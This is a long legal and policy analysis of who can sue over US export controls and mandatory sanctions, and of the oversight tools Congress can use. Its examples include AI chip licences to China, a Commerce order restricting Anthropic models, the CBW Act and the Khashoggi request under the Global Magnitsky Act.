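Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the main opinion, suggested that the answer might differ in a case where Congress had given the plaintiffs a right to sue, or where the executive had "wholly abandoned" its statutory responsibilities. Sanctions and export licenses also differ from arrests because they affect markets and can cause a business an ordinary commercial loss. But a human rights group that wanted earlier sanctions on Russia would very probably lose at this step.

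A chip license can hurt identifiable businesses. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, lists several that might sue over Nvidia's H20 and H200 licenses: rival chipmakers, cloud companies with Chinese customers, AI developers that compete with the Chinese buyers, and American customers who wait longer or pay more for chips. Dong argues that because Trump's remarks tied the licenses to the revenue payments, any harm from the licenses comes from the illegal payments.

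That connection is weaker than it looks, because if a court struck down only the payment, Commerce could issue the same licenses without charge and an American cloud company would face the same competition. A customer with a delayed order has a more concrete loss but would have to show that the chips it wanted were going to China, where Nvidia has halted its H200 shipments. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says it is uncertain who could sue. The chip companies have reason not to sue, since they want to keep their licenses.

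Potential plaintiffs may also not know that a license exists, because Commerce normally keeps applications confidential. In November 2026, the public learned that companies had applied to sell more than 3.4 million advanced chips to China, but only because lawmakers released the records (Dhar, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*).

### ECRA's exemption from ordinary review

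The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) directs courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains. Congress removed that remedy for most export controls. The U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the APA's sections "551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706". Sections 701 through 706 contain the right to sue and the power to compel action. The exemption has two exceptions, both for penalty proceedings.

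Section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, isn't on the list, so people can still request BIS's records. But ECRA requires Commerce to withhold license applications unless the Secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest. The 1979 export law contained a similar exemption from judicial review, and a paper in a National Academies report on that law argued that courts could review more of Commerce's decisions without endangering national security.

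A plaintiff can still argue that Commerce acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers. FedEx tried this after paying $500,000 to settle charges that it had carried aircraft parts to recipients on the Entity List, arguing that ECRA did not allow Commerce to punish a carrier for unknowingly helping someone else break the rules. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) and called this type of suit "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The plaintiff must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", which requires more than an ordinary legal mistake.

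Later that month the D.C. Circuit applied this standard again in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a case brought by a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on the Entity List over forced labor. ECRA's instruction to keep the list mentions weapons, terrorism, hostile military programs and threats to infrastructure, but not human rights. The company argued that Commerce could therefore list foreign firms only for the reasons mentioned. But another clause lets the Secretary take "any other action" necessary to carry out the act, whose purposes include human rights. The court found no "clear and mandatory" prohibition and refused to suspend the listing.

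The court also doubted that an agency acts *ultra vires* when it breaks its own regulations. This matters for AI chips because most of the limits on H200 sales, including the volume cap and the laboratory test, come from BIS's regulations, not from ECRA. If BIS approved a sale without the test, a rival might be unable to challenge the license under this doctrine.

The fee ban is a much better basis for a suit. Dong points out that "no fee may be charged" is the kind of specific command that FedEx and the textile company could not identify. Courts would still have to decide whether the H200 tariff is a fee "in connection with" a license, and the Congressional Research Service found no decision interpreting those words.

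The Supreme Court has since endorsed the same strict limits on *ultra vires* suits in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), but it also overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024). Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, sees the overruling as a particular problem for agencies that rely on broad terms such as "national security". It may change less for BIS than for other agencies, since the D.C. Circuit gave Commerce more deference than *Chevron* required, partly because the cases involved foreign affairs.

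Plaintiffs have even less chance in the western states. In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), 22 states and the District of Columbia challenged a rule that removed 3D-printed gun files from the State Department's Munitions List. The APA gives the government's general consent to such suits, but the court concluded that ECRA's exemption removes that consent for Commerce's decisions, which in effect makes them unreviewable. The D.C. Circuit instead relies on a tradition, older than the APA, of letting people sue officials who exceed their powers.

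### Constitutional claims, mandamus and the President

ECRA does not bar constitutional claims. Dong relies on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee raise such claims even though the law left dismissals to the agency's director. A chip exporter could therefore argue that a payment for its license is an unconstitutional export tax.

Courts sometimes rule against the government on constitutional grounds in national security disputes. In August 2026, a California judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by designating it a supply-chain risk (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The following month, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, but neither case involved ECRA.

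A plaintiff cannot treat every statutory violation as a constitutional one. The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closing of a naval shipyard. A claim that a President only exceeded or ignored a statute is normally a statutory claim.

Plaintiffs can also still seek mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear duty owed to the plaintiff when no other adequate remedy exists. It suits simple tasks, such as handing over a document that the law entitles someone to receive. It would be hard to use against Commerce for failing to control a dangerous technology, because ECRA leaves the choice of controls largely to the Secretary, who owes the duty to the public as a whole.

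The CBW Act has no exemption like ECRA's, but it assigns its duties to the President. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the APA. A plaintiff would sue the Secretary of State, who makes the CBW Act finding under President Clinton's 1993 delegation. The Secretary could reply that a delegated presidential decision is still the President's. Trial judges disagreed about this argument in two cases on oil pipelines from Canada, for which State issues permits under presidential authority. A judge in Washington, D.C., refused to review a permit in 2009, and a judge in Minnesota allowed review in 2010.

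### A duty specific enough to enforce

Under the APA, a court can compel an agency to take only a discrete action that the law requires. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to keep off-road vehicles out of land that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The statute required the bureau to manage the land so as not to impair its suitability for protection. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to enforce that requirement because it set a goal and left the bureau to choose the means.

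Section 1758 of ECRA would be hard to enforce even without the exemption from review, partly because it requires only an ongoing process. *Agency Delay* describes a later case involving a similar requirement. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department began reviewing its environmental procedures and then did nothing visible for more than six years. The law required agencies to "continue to review" those procedures, but the court held that this did not oblige the department to finish.

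Some judges read such commands more broadly. The Ninth Circuit ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update its lead dust standards even though the statute set no deadline for doing so. The court inferred a continuing duty from Congress's aim of eliminating lead paint hazards quickly. ECRA's purposes would help a plaintiff less because they include limiting export controls as well as imposing them.

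The CBW Act's requirement to determine within 60 days whether a government used chemical weapons easily passes the *Norton* test because it calls for one decision about one government by a set date. It is harder to prove when the 60 days began.

### When officials choose not to enforce

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce, because the agency must judge the strength of a case, its chance of success and the best use of its staff. The case arose after the Food and Drug Administration refused a request from death row prisoners to stop states from using unapproved drugs in executions.

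The presumption no longer holds when the statute itself sets guidelines for enforcement. In an earlier labor case, *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the statute provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue over a union election after finding probable cause of a violation, so courts could review the reasons for not suing. The Court in *Heckler* also left open whether judges could review a policy so extreme that it amounted to an "abdication" of the agency's responsibilities. The blanket promise not to enforce the TikTok ban is closer to abdication than the usual decision to drop a case is.

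Commerce's handling of Megaspeed would almost certainly fall within *Heckler*'s presumption against judicial review, because ECRA does not tell BIS which violators to pursue. The CBW Act gives the executive less freedom because it lists five factors to consider and sets a deadline. A finding about a foreign government is also different from a decision to prosecute. The Supreme Court reviewed Commerce's refusal to certify Japan in *Japan Whaling*, a year after *Heckler*, although the government won.

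### How long is too long

If a statute sets no date, most courts use six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called the TRAC factors:

- whether the time taken follows a "rule of reason"
- any timetable or other sign of the speed Congress expected
- whether the delay threatens health and welfare, which makes it less tolerable than a purely economic delay
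- how hurrying this decision would affect the agency's more important work
- what interests the delay harms, and how badly
- the fact that a court may find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith

The length of the delay usually matters most. Courts often stop tolerating delay after two or three years, but the results are hard to predict. The TRAC court allowed a five-year delay because the Federal Communications Commission promised to move quickly. In another case, the D.C. Circuit found that nearly six years was too long for a rule on workplace exposure to cadmium, a toxic metal, and ordered the agency to finish within months.

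A statutory deadline helps the plaintiff, though how much depends on where the case is filed. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighboring states, held that a court must order an agency to act once it has missed a fixed deadline, and the Ninth Circuit agrees. The case concerned protected habitat for the silvery minnow, and the government blamed its delay on a backlog caused by a congressional spending freeze. The court rejected that excuse because the word "shall" in the statute made the duty mandatory.

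Courts in Washington, D.C., still weigh the TRAC factors. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration admitted it had repeatedly missed a 180-day deadline for generic drug applications. The D.C. Circuit refused to intervene because an order would only have moved one company ahead of others in line. The State Department could not easily use that argument for a CBW Act finding, since it rarely has more than one or two such cases. It could more plausibly argue that a rushed finding might damage an intelligence operation or a negotiation.

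### What the winner gets

Under the APA, a court can order an agency to make a required decision but cannot "specify what the action must be". A judge could tell the Secretary of State to finish a chemical weapons determination within 30 days, but the Secretary could still lawfully decide that the evidence was insufficient.

A court could do more once the Secretary had found that a government used chemical or biological weapons. The CBW Act then requires all five first-round sanctions "forthwith", which leaves little to decide unless the Secretary issues a waiver. In the second round, the court could order the executive to impose at least three of the six measures but could not choose which ones.

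*In re Aiken County* (2013) is the strongest modern decision against open refusal to carry out a statute. Congress had required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider an application to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and to approve or reject it within three years, or four with an extension. The Obama administration opposed the site, and the commission shut down its review with about $11 million still available for it. A divided D.C. Circuit panel granted mandamus. Then-Judge Kavanaugh wrote that the President may not decline to follow a statutory mandate "simply because of policy objections".

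The order had limited practical effect. Judge Merrick Garland argued in dissent that it would be futile, because $11 million could not pay for a complete review. The commission resumed work and finished its safety report in 2015, but it has never ruled on the application. The decision still matters for sanctions law because the court rejected policy disagreement and a guess about future funding as excuses for stopping required work.

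The foreign aid litigation of 2025 was less encouraging. Aid groups sued after the Trump administration withheld money Congress had appropriated. In *Global Health Council v. Trump*, the D.C. Circuit relied on *Dalton* to hold that the groups could not recast their statutory claim as a constitutional one. In September, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. The Court thought the Impoundment Control Act, which governs withheld funds, probably barred the groups' APA claim, and it gave weight to the executive's interest in foreign affairs. Authority to spend the money was due to expire four days later, so even a temporary order could decide the outcome.

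Importers did much better in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Unlike someone who wants an overdue sanction imposed, they had a clear financial injury and wanted the government to stop doing something.

### Suits over chips and AI models

No one appears to have sued to cancel an AI chip license. The Congressional Research Service reports that two Nvidia shareholders went to a Delaware court in January 2026 over the H200 payments, but they asked only to see company records.

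ECRA came closer to a test that June, when Commerce ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as a confidential letter that used BIS's power to tell one company that it needs a license. Anthropic shut off the models for everyone. Legion, an American legal software company, sued on June 23. It had lost a tool it used to build its products, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

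Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Harvard essay partly supports that view. A user who sends a question to a model receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is doubtful that the developer has exported the model. Commerce could reply that a foreign rival can collect enough answers to train a copy. No judge decided the issue, because the government withdrew the order and Legion dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026).

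### A missed CBW Act deadline

Suppose that on January 10 American officials receive laboratory results showing that the government of Varesh, an invented country, used sarin on a rebel town. The Secretary of State announces that the evidence is persuasive but makes no determination by March 11, the 60-day deadline, or during the following year. Sable Air, a Denver-based airline, competes with Varesh's state airline, which is negotiating an Export-Import Bank guarantee to buy six jets.

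Sable has an unusually good claim to standing. Contracts signed before the determination would generally be exempt from the ban on government credit, so each month of delay gives Sable's rival more time to secure cheaper financing. Delta Air Lines brought a similar challenge to the bank's support for Air India, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on the merits in 2013. A relative of someone killed in the attack would have suffered a far worse injury, but sanctions could not undo it.

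Sable sues the Secretary under the APA in Colorado, where it has its headquarters. The Secretary argues that the decision is really the President's, and Sable could lose on that point. If it doesn't, it can point to a discrete 60-day duty and to the announcement, which shows that the clock started. The statute's five factors and its deadline also give Sable a good argument against the *Heckler* presumption that courts can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Under *Forest Guardians*, the judge would then have to order a determination without weighing the TRAC factors for unreasonable delay.

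The Secretary could then find that Varesh's government was not responsible, and the judge could not substitute a different conclusion. The Secretary could also find the government responsible but waive the credit ban on the ground that the waiver was essential to national security. Timing would also be a problem in many real cases. The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, and the Skripal finding was at least 56 days late. A suit filed the day after the finding was due could have been moot before the government had to answer.

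### An unlawful chip license

Suppose Commerce approves the sale of 60,000 advanced chips to a Chinese research company. A leaked memorandum, signed by the official who approved the license, concludes that the chips would make a "material contribution" to missile design but recommends approval because the sale would help American industry. Brightwater, a cloud company in Virginia, has a contract for 5,000 of the same chips, and the supplier has written that it will delay delivery to fill the Chinese order.

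Brightwater has a concrete injury and a letter connecting that injury to the license. It cannot use the APA, so it files an *ultra vires* claim in Washington. ECRA provides that Commerce "shall deny" a license for exports that would contribute materially to missiles, and the official has conceded that this condition applies. *Norton*, *Heckler* and the TRAC factors are not obstacles, because Brightwater is challenging a license that Commerce granted, not a failure to act. It would need an immediate injunction, since a ruling after the chips reached China would be of little use.

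The case depends almost entirely on the memorandum. If the official had written that the contribution was not material, Brightwater would be challenging a judgment about weapons and national security, and the D.C. Circuit would almost certainly defer to Commerce. Even with the memorandum, Commerce could withdraw the license, review the evidence again and issue a new license with a different finding. Brightwater would then have to show that no honest official could have reached that finding.

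## Reports, audits and votes in Congress

When the executive skips a required step, Congress can respond without suing. It can demand a report, read confidential license files, send in auditors, question officials under oath, withhold money, delay appointments or pass another law. Only a new law can by itself impose a sanction or stop a shipment, and it needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Most of the other remedies produce information, often long after the decision it concerns.

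### Reports due on a schedule

Section 4824 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to issue a report on ECRA by December 31 each year, covering the fiscal year that ended three months earlier. The report must discuss how well the controls address security threats, how long licenses take, which technologies the executive branch identified under section 1758, and whether it controlled them. It must also summarize approved license applications for "proscribed persons".

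The reporting schedule is slow compared with the pace of chip sales. Commerce began approving H200 sales to China after President Trump's December 2025 announcement, so those approvals belong in the report due on December 31, 2026. By then, some buyers will have held licenses for most of a year. Commerce can also meet the summary requirement without naming any buyers, and the section sets no penalty for a late report.

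The yearly licensing report that the U.S. Congress added in 2025 is more specific. For each application, it must list the applicant, the item, the buyer, the estimated value, the decision and the submission date, along with the results of any checks on how buyers used their goods. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), the report covers only buyers that are in arms-embargoed countries and on either the Entity List or the Military End-User List. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is separate, so a license to sell chips to Tencent or Alibaba would not appear in the report just because the Pentagon lists them.

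Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that Congress could already request the information covered by the 2025 law. The law's advantage is that Congress now receives it each year without having to ask. The public may see only the aggregate statistics.

The President must also notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees "in advance" of any proposed amendment to the export rules and explain the reasons for it, under section 4821. The section sets no minimum notice period, so a notice sent the evening before publication would arguably comply, and neither committee can block the amendment.

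Agencies fail to file required reports even when the work is simple. Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the State Department must send Congress the international agreements that federal agencies make. Congress passed the act after a Senate subcommittee discovered military aid and base agreements that the executive branch had made without telling Congress. Since September 2023, the act has also covered many nonbinding arrangements. The department must report each agreement or arrangement the month after it is signed and again the month after it takes effect, and must cite the legal authority for it.

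GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) examined the 311 agreements and arrangements that State reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third were late at one stage or both, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. One agreement, concluded on November 4, 2024, was due to Congress by the end of December but did not arrive until the end of March. About half the time, State also missed the 120-day deadline for publishing the texts on its website.

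These delays are harder to excuse than a late chemical weapons finding, because the document already exists and nobody has to weigh intelligence. State did not track which of its offices or which other agencies were late. It also failed to collect information on the legal authority for nonbinding arrangements, although the act requires it to report that authority. State accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations and rejected two.

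Congress has been trying for decades to fix the late reporting of agreements. In 1978 it required the President to explain every agreement sent late in a yearly report, but it let that requirement lapse in 2000. In fiscal years 1988, 1989 and 2005 through 2007, it barred agencies from spending money to carry out any agreement that State had not sent within 60 days. GAO cited earlier studies that found late reporting from 1976 to 1999 and again from 2006 to 2013.

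The same act could apply to an agreement on chip exports. In December 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks asked Commerce for the text of any agreement with another government that allowed the H200 sales, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). If such an agreement exists and the act covers it, State should have sent it to the foreign affairs committees without being asked.

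### Confidential license records

ECRA keeps license applications from the public but not from Congress. In 1975, Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to give a House subcommittee reports that American companies had filed about the Arab boycott of Israel, arguing that the export law then in force made them confidential. The subcommittee voted to hold him in contempt, and he handed over the reports the next month.

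Section 4820 of the U.S. Code requires Commerce to make export control information, including license applications, available to a committee with jurisdiction when its chairman or ranking minority member asks. The minority party therefore has the same right to see the files as the majority, which is unusual in congressional oversight. But the section sets no deadline for Commerce to respond.

It is unclear whether a ranking member could enforce a request in court. In the nearest precedent, *Maloney v. Murphy* (2020), the D.C. Circuit allowed House Democrats to sue for records under a different statute that gives a minority of a committee the right to request them. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and then vacated it in 2023, after the members dropped their suit.

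In December 2025, Warren and Meeks, the ranking members of the two committees that oversee export controls, asked for all the H200 applications. Section 4820 entitled them to those records. They also asked to be told of each approval within 48 hours and to be briefed before Commerce approved anything, but those requests depended on Commerce's goodwill.

Publishing the records is harder than getting them. A committee may not disclose information that a company submitted in confidence unless "the full committee determines" that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell chips to China. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* quotes the committee using the statute's national interest wording. The bureau told reporters that it had already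 given Congress the details of both approved and rejected applications.

*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), an announcement by House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans, attributes the release to the chairman's own authority and mentions no vote. ECRA gives the decision to release to the full committee, so if Mast acted alone, he skipped a required step. Section 4820 sets no penalty for such a disclosure.

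The records covered decisions through May 11, so the public learned of them more than six months after the last one. Committee members asked about the sales in the meantime, and in July Under Secretary Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Keeping quiet became politically harder in the autumn, after reports that Huang had had an affair with the former Megaspeed executive suspected of spying for China.

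The committee had also released figures in October 2021 on licenses to supply Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reports that Commerce had approved 301 licenses worth almost $103 billion in about six months. BIS objected that "an arbitrary snapshot in time" could politicize licensing and misrepresent the departments' security judgments.

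That objection has some merit, because a total does not show the conditions attached or how sensitive the goods are. But Commerce could answer it by using the Secretary's power to publish better figures.

### Auditors and inspectors general

GAO can start an audit when a law requires one, when a committee asks for one, or on its own initiative. It can see license records that the public cannot. Congress required the audit of the State Department's international agreements in the same law that expanded the reporting duty, and it ordered further reviews every three years for nine years. Such a requirement stays in force whichever party controls Congress.

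GAO's audits are slow. Its review of State's agreements began in March 2025 and was published in June 2026. A review of a chip license that took as long would probably be published after the chips had been delivered. GAO also cannot order an agency to change anything, and State never adopted the six-month cycle that GAO recommended for the department's INKSNA reports. GAO's power to get documents from an unwilling White House is also doubtful. In 2002, a judge dismissed a suit by GAO's head against Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy task force, on the grounds that GAO's head lacked standing.

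Inspectors general do similar work from inside the departments. In May 2019 Pompeo declared an emergency so that the government could sell about $8.1 billion in arms to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan without waiting for the usual congressional review. Members of Congress asked the State Department's inspector general, Steve Linick, to investigate. Trump removed Linick at Pompeo's request in May 2020, before the inquiry ended.

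Linick's office published its report that August. It found that Pompeo had followed the procedure for declaring an emergency but that the department had not fully assessed the risk the weapons posed to civilians. It did not judge whether there had been an emergency, because the law does not define the term. An auditor can check whether an official signed the right certification much more easily than he can check whether the official's judgment was sound. Most of the discretion that mandatory sanctions laws leave to officials lies in judgments of that kind.

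Inspectors general are also easier to remove than the law suggests. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the State Department's, without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice and reasons. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### Subpoenas and hearings

A committee can invite a witness or subpoena one, and the threat of a subpoena is often enough to make a company cooperate. After the reports about Huang, the chairmen of three House committees asked him to appear. Mollenkamp reports that one of them, John Moolenaar, said they would subpoena Huang if he would not agree to a date. On November 12 they proposed a closed interview with him on December 1 and another with Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, on December 2. Nvidia had licenses to protect and little to gain from refusing. Both men had agreed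 by November 17, according to *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Republicans.

The interviews are directly relevant to ECRA's ban on license fees. Meeks said afterward that Trump had started the effort to collect a share of Nvidia's H200 profits and had first demanded 50 percent (Tom's Hardware, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). Meeks also said that Teter had objected to the earlier H20 payment plan and that the administration then designed the H200 tariff to get around the Constitution.

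If that is accurate, it is the best evidence so far that the tariff was a substitute for a prohibited license fee. Without it, a court would have to infer this from the timing. But Meeks, a critic of the policy, was summarizing a closed interview, and he said Huang's account had differed. The transcripts would show what the witnesses said.

Huang also testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. PBS News reported that he apologized for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. His statement about smuggling matters to BIS because an exporter with reason to suspect diversion must look into it before selling more.

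Officials can resist subpoenas for much longer than companies can. If a President tells an official not to comply, the House can vote to hold the official in contempt, but federal prosecutors work for the Justice Department and generally do not bring such cases. The House can sue instead. It subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Donald McGahn, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A statute lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in court, but not against federal officials who refuse for official reasons.

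Letters and hearings can still embarrass an agency. In a letter to BIS dated July 27, 2026, and published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained that the bureau was holding routine applications past the 90-day limit. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. The senators could not decide applications themselves, so the letter's effect depended on whether the bureau cared what they thought.

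### Requests that require an answer

Some sanctions laws let committee leaders trigger a deadline for the President. Under the CBW Act, a chairman's request requires the President to report on the evidence within 60 days. The Global Magnitsky Human Rights Accountability Act of 2016, which allows sanctions on foreigners for serious human rights abuses and corruption, goes further by requiring the President to make a finding when committee leaders request one.

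Under that act, the chairman and the ranking member of one committee must sign a human rights request together. Within 120 days the President "shall" determine whether the named person committed the abuse and tell the two members whether he has imposed or intends to impose sanctions. Because the sanctions remain optional, a President could comply in full by finding that someone ordered a murder and declining to sanction that person.

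On October 2, 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Eight days later the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Republican Bob Corker and Democrat Bob Menendez, sent Trump a request under the act, joined by 20 other senators. In November the Treasury Department imposed sanctions on 17 Saudis. Trump said "maybe he did and maybe he didn't" about whether Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman knew of the killing, and Corker and Menendez asked him to address the crown prince's responsibility specifically.

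The answer to the first letter was due in early February 2019. Pompeo wrote to the committee about the sanctions already in place but did not say whether the crown prince was responsible. An administration official told reporters that the President "maintains his discretion to decline to act on congressional committee requests when appropriate". The official was relying on what President Obama wrote when he signed the act in December 2016, that the separation of powers limits Congress's ability to dictate how the executive carries out the law.

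The refusal is hard to reconcile with the word "shall". It was also open, unlike the delays over Russia and Sudan, where the State Department never claimed a right not to decide. A finding that the crown prince was not responsible would have satisfied the act, but the Senate had already passed a resolution in December blaming him, and several senators had left a CIA briefing convinced that he was responsible.

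Congress tried again in the defense authorization act of December 2019, which required the Director of National Intelligence to send, within 30 days, an unclassified report on who was responsible for Khashoggi's killing. The office instead sent a classified report and said it could not declassify more. In February 2021, under President Biden, a new director released a short assessment that the crown prince had approved an operation "to capture or kill" Khashoggi. Biden imposed sanctions on a former Saudi intelligence official and on the unit that took part, but not on the crown prince. The finding was released more than 28 months after the killing, and the change of President did more to produce it than either law.

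### Money and nominees

Congress can bar an agency from spending money on a particular action. For years it has used spending bills to stop the government from requiring export licenses for most shipments to Canada of gun parts worth $500 or less. The condition works because it prohibits an action, and an official who spends money anyway violates a separate law on appropriations.

Making officials do more is harder. If BIS is slow to control a technology, cutting its budget would leave fewer people to write the rule. Congress can instead withhold money that matters more to the official than to the program. In its defense authorization act of December 2025, it held back a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he delivered overdue reports and video of strikes on boats. It could do the same to a Commerce Secretary. The President would have to sign that law too, but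 he would rarely veto a large bill over one official's travel.

A single senator can delay an appointment by placing a hold on it, a notice that the senator will object to a quick vote. In February 2021 Senator Ted Cruz placed one on Gina Raimondo, Biden's choice for Commerce Secretary, and said he would lift it when the administration committed to keeping Huawei on the Entity List. Raimondo had told senators in writing that she had no reason to believe the companies on the list did not belong there. The Senate confirmed her on March 2, and Huawei stayed on the list. The company probably would have stayed on without the hold, since the administration had given no sign of wanting to remove it.

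Cruz put more pressure on Biden over the Nord Stream 2 waiver by holding up dozens of State Department nominees. In December 2021 he released 32 of them in return for a Senate vote on his bill to impose the sanctions. The bill failed the next month, with 55 of the 60 votes it needed. Such holds are weaker now because the Republican majority changed Senate practice in September 2025 so that it could confirm large groups of lower-ranking nominees in a single vote.

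### Why a vote of disapproval rarely works

Congress used to have an easier check, the legislative veto, which allowed one or both houses to cancel an executive decision without the President's consent. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 let the two houses block a large foreign arms sale this way. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the House of Representatives canceled the suspension by a resolution it passed alone. The Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. It held that Congress makes law when it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature, including executive officials. Both houses must therefore pass the measure and present it to the President to sign or veto.

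Justice Byron White, who later wrote the majority opinion in the whaling case, dissented. He counted nearly 200 statutes with legislative vetoes and thought the decision left Congress with a bad choice. Congress could either try to write detailed rules for every situation in advance or give the executive broad power and lose control over how officials used it. ECRA is an example of the second option.

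In 1986 Congress rewrote the arms sales law so that blocking a sale requires a joint resolution of disapproval. A majority in each house can still pass one, but a President who proposed the sale will almost certainly veto it. Overriding the veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with either kind of resolution. It came close in 1981, before *Chadha*, when the House voted 301 to 111 to stop a sale of radar planes to Saudi Arabia but the Senate refused, 52 to 48. In 1986 both houses voted by large majorities to disapprove a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. Reagan removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package and vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto.

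The 2019 dispute began with an informal custom under which the State Department waits for the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees to clear a large sale before it formally notifies Congress. Menendez had used this custom since 2018 to hold back precision-guided bombs for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Pompeo's emergency declaration bypassed both his objection and the 30-day formal review.

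In June 2019 the Senate passed 22 resolutions against the emergency sales, one for each sale. The House passed three of them in July, and Trump vetoed all three. The Senate's attempts to override the vetoes won at most 46 votes, so after 66 days on the matter Congress had not blocked any of the sales.

Congress also failed to stop the executive branch from easing sanctions on Russia, though the President did not have to use a veto. CAATSA allows Congress to review a President's plans to ease certain sanctions on Russia. In January 2019 the House voted 362 to 53 to keep sanctions on the aluminum producer Rusal and two related companies. In the Senate, 57 members voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and Treasury lifted the sanctions that month.

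*Chadha* also gives the executive its best argument against the Khashoggi request. If Congress cannot change an official's duties without passing a law, two senators presumably cannot do it with a letter. The reply is that a law had already imposed the duty to answer, and the letter only triggered it. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

ArcaMax reports that Mast has proposed a bill that would let Congress block a chip export license by joint resolution, and that he compared it to the controls on arms sales. A President who favored the sale could veto that resolution as well.

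### What changes in January 2027

| Remedy | Speed | What it can force | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled report | Yearly or monthly, and often late | Information for named committees | Neither party, once the law is in place |
| License records | No deadline | Disclosure to the committee | Either party's leader can ask, but only the full committee can publish |
| GAO audit | Often more than a year | Findings and recommendations | Either party can ask, or a law can require it |
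| Subpoena | Weeks for a company, sometimes years for an official | Testimony and documents | Mainly the majority |
| CBW Act request | 60 days | A report on the evidence | The chairman, after consulting the ranking member |
| Global Magnitsky request | 120 days | A finding, though Trump refused to make one in 2019 | Leaders of both parties, acting together |
| Funding condition | Usually tied to yearly bills | An end to a particular use of money | The majority, with the President's signature or an override |
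| Hold on a nominee | Immediate | A delay | Any senator |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Within 30 days for most arms sales | A halt to the sale | In practice, two thirds of both houses |

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The change will matter most for subpoenas. Meeks, who is in line to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee, has said Huang and Teter will face more questions, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026).

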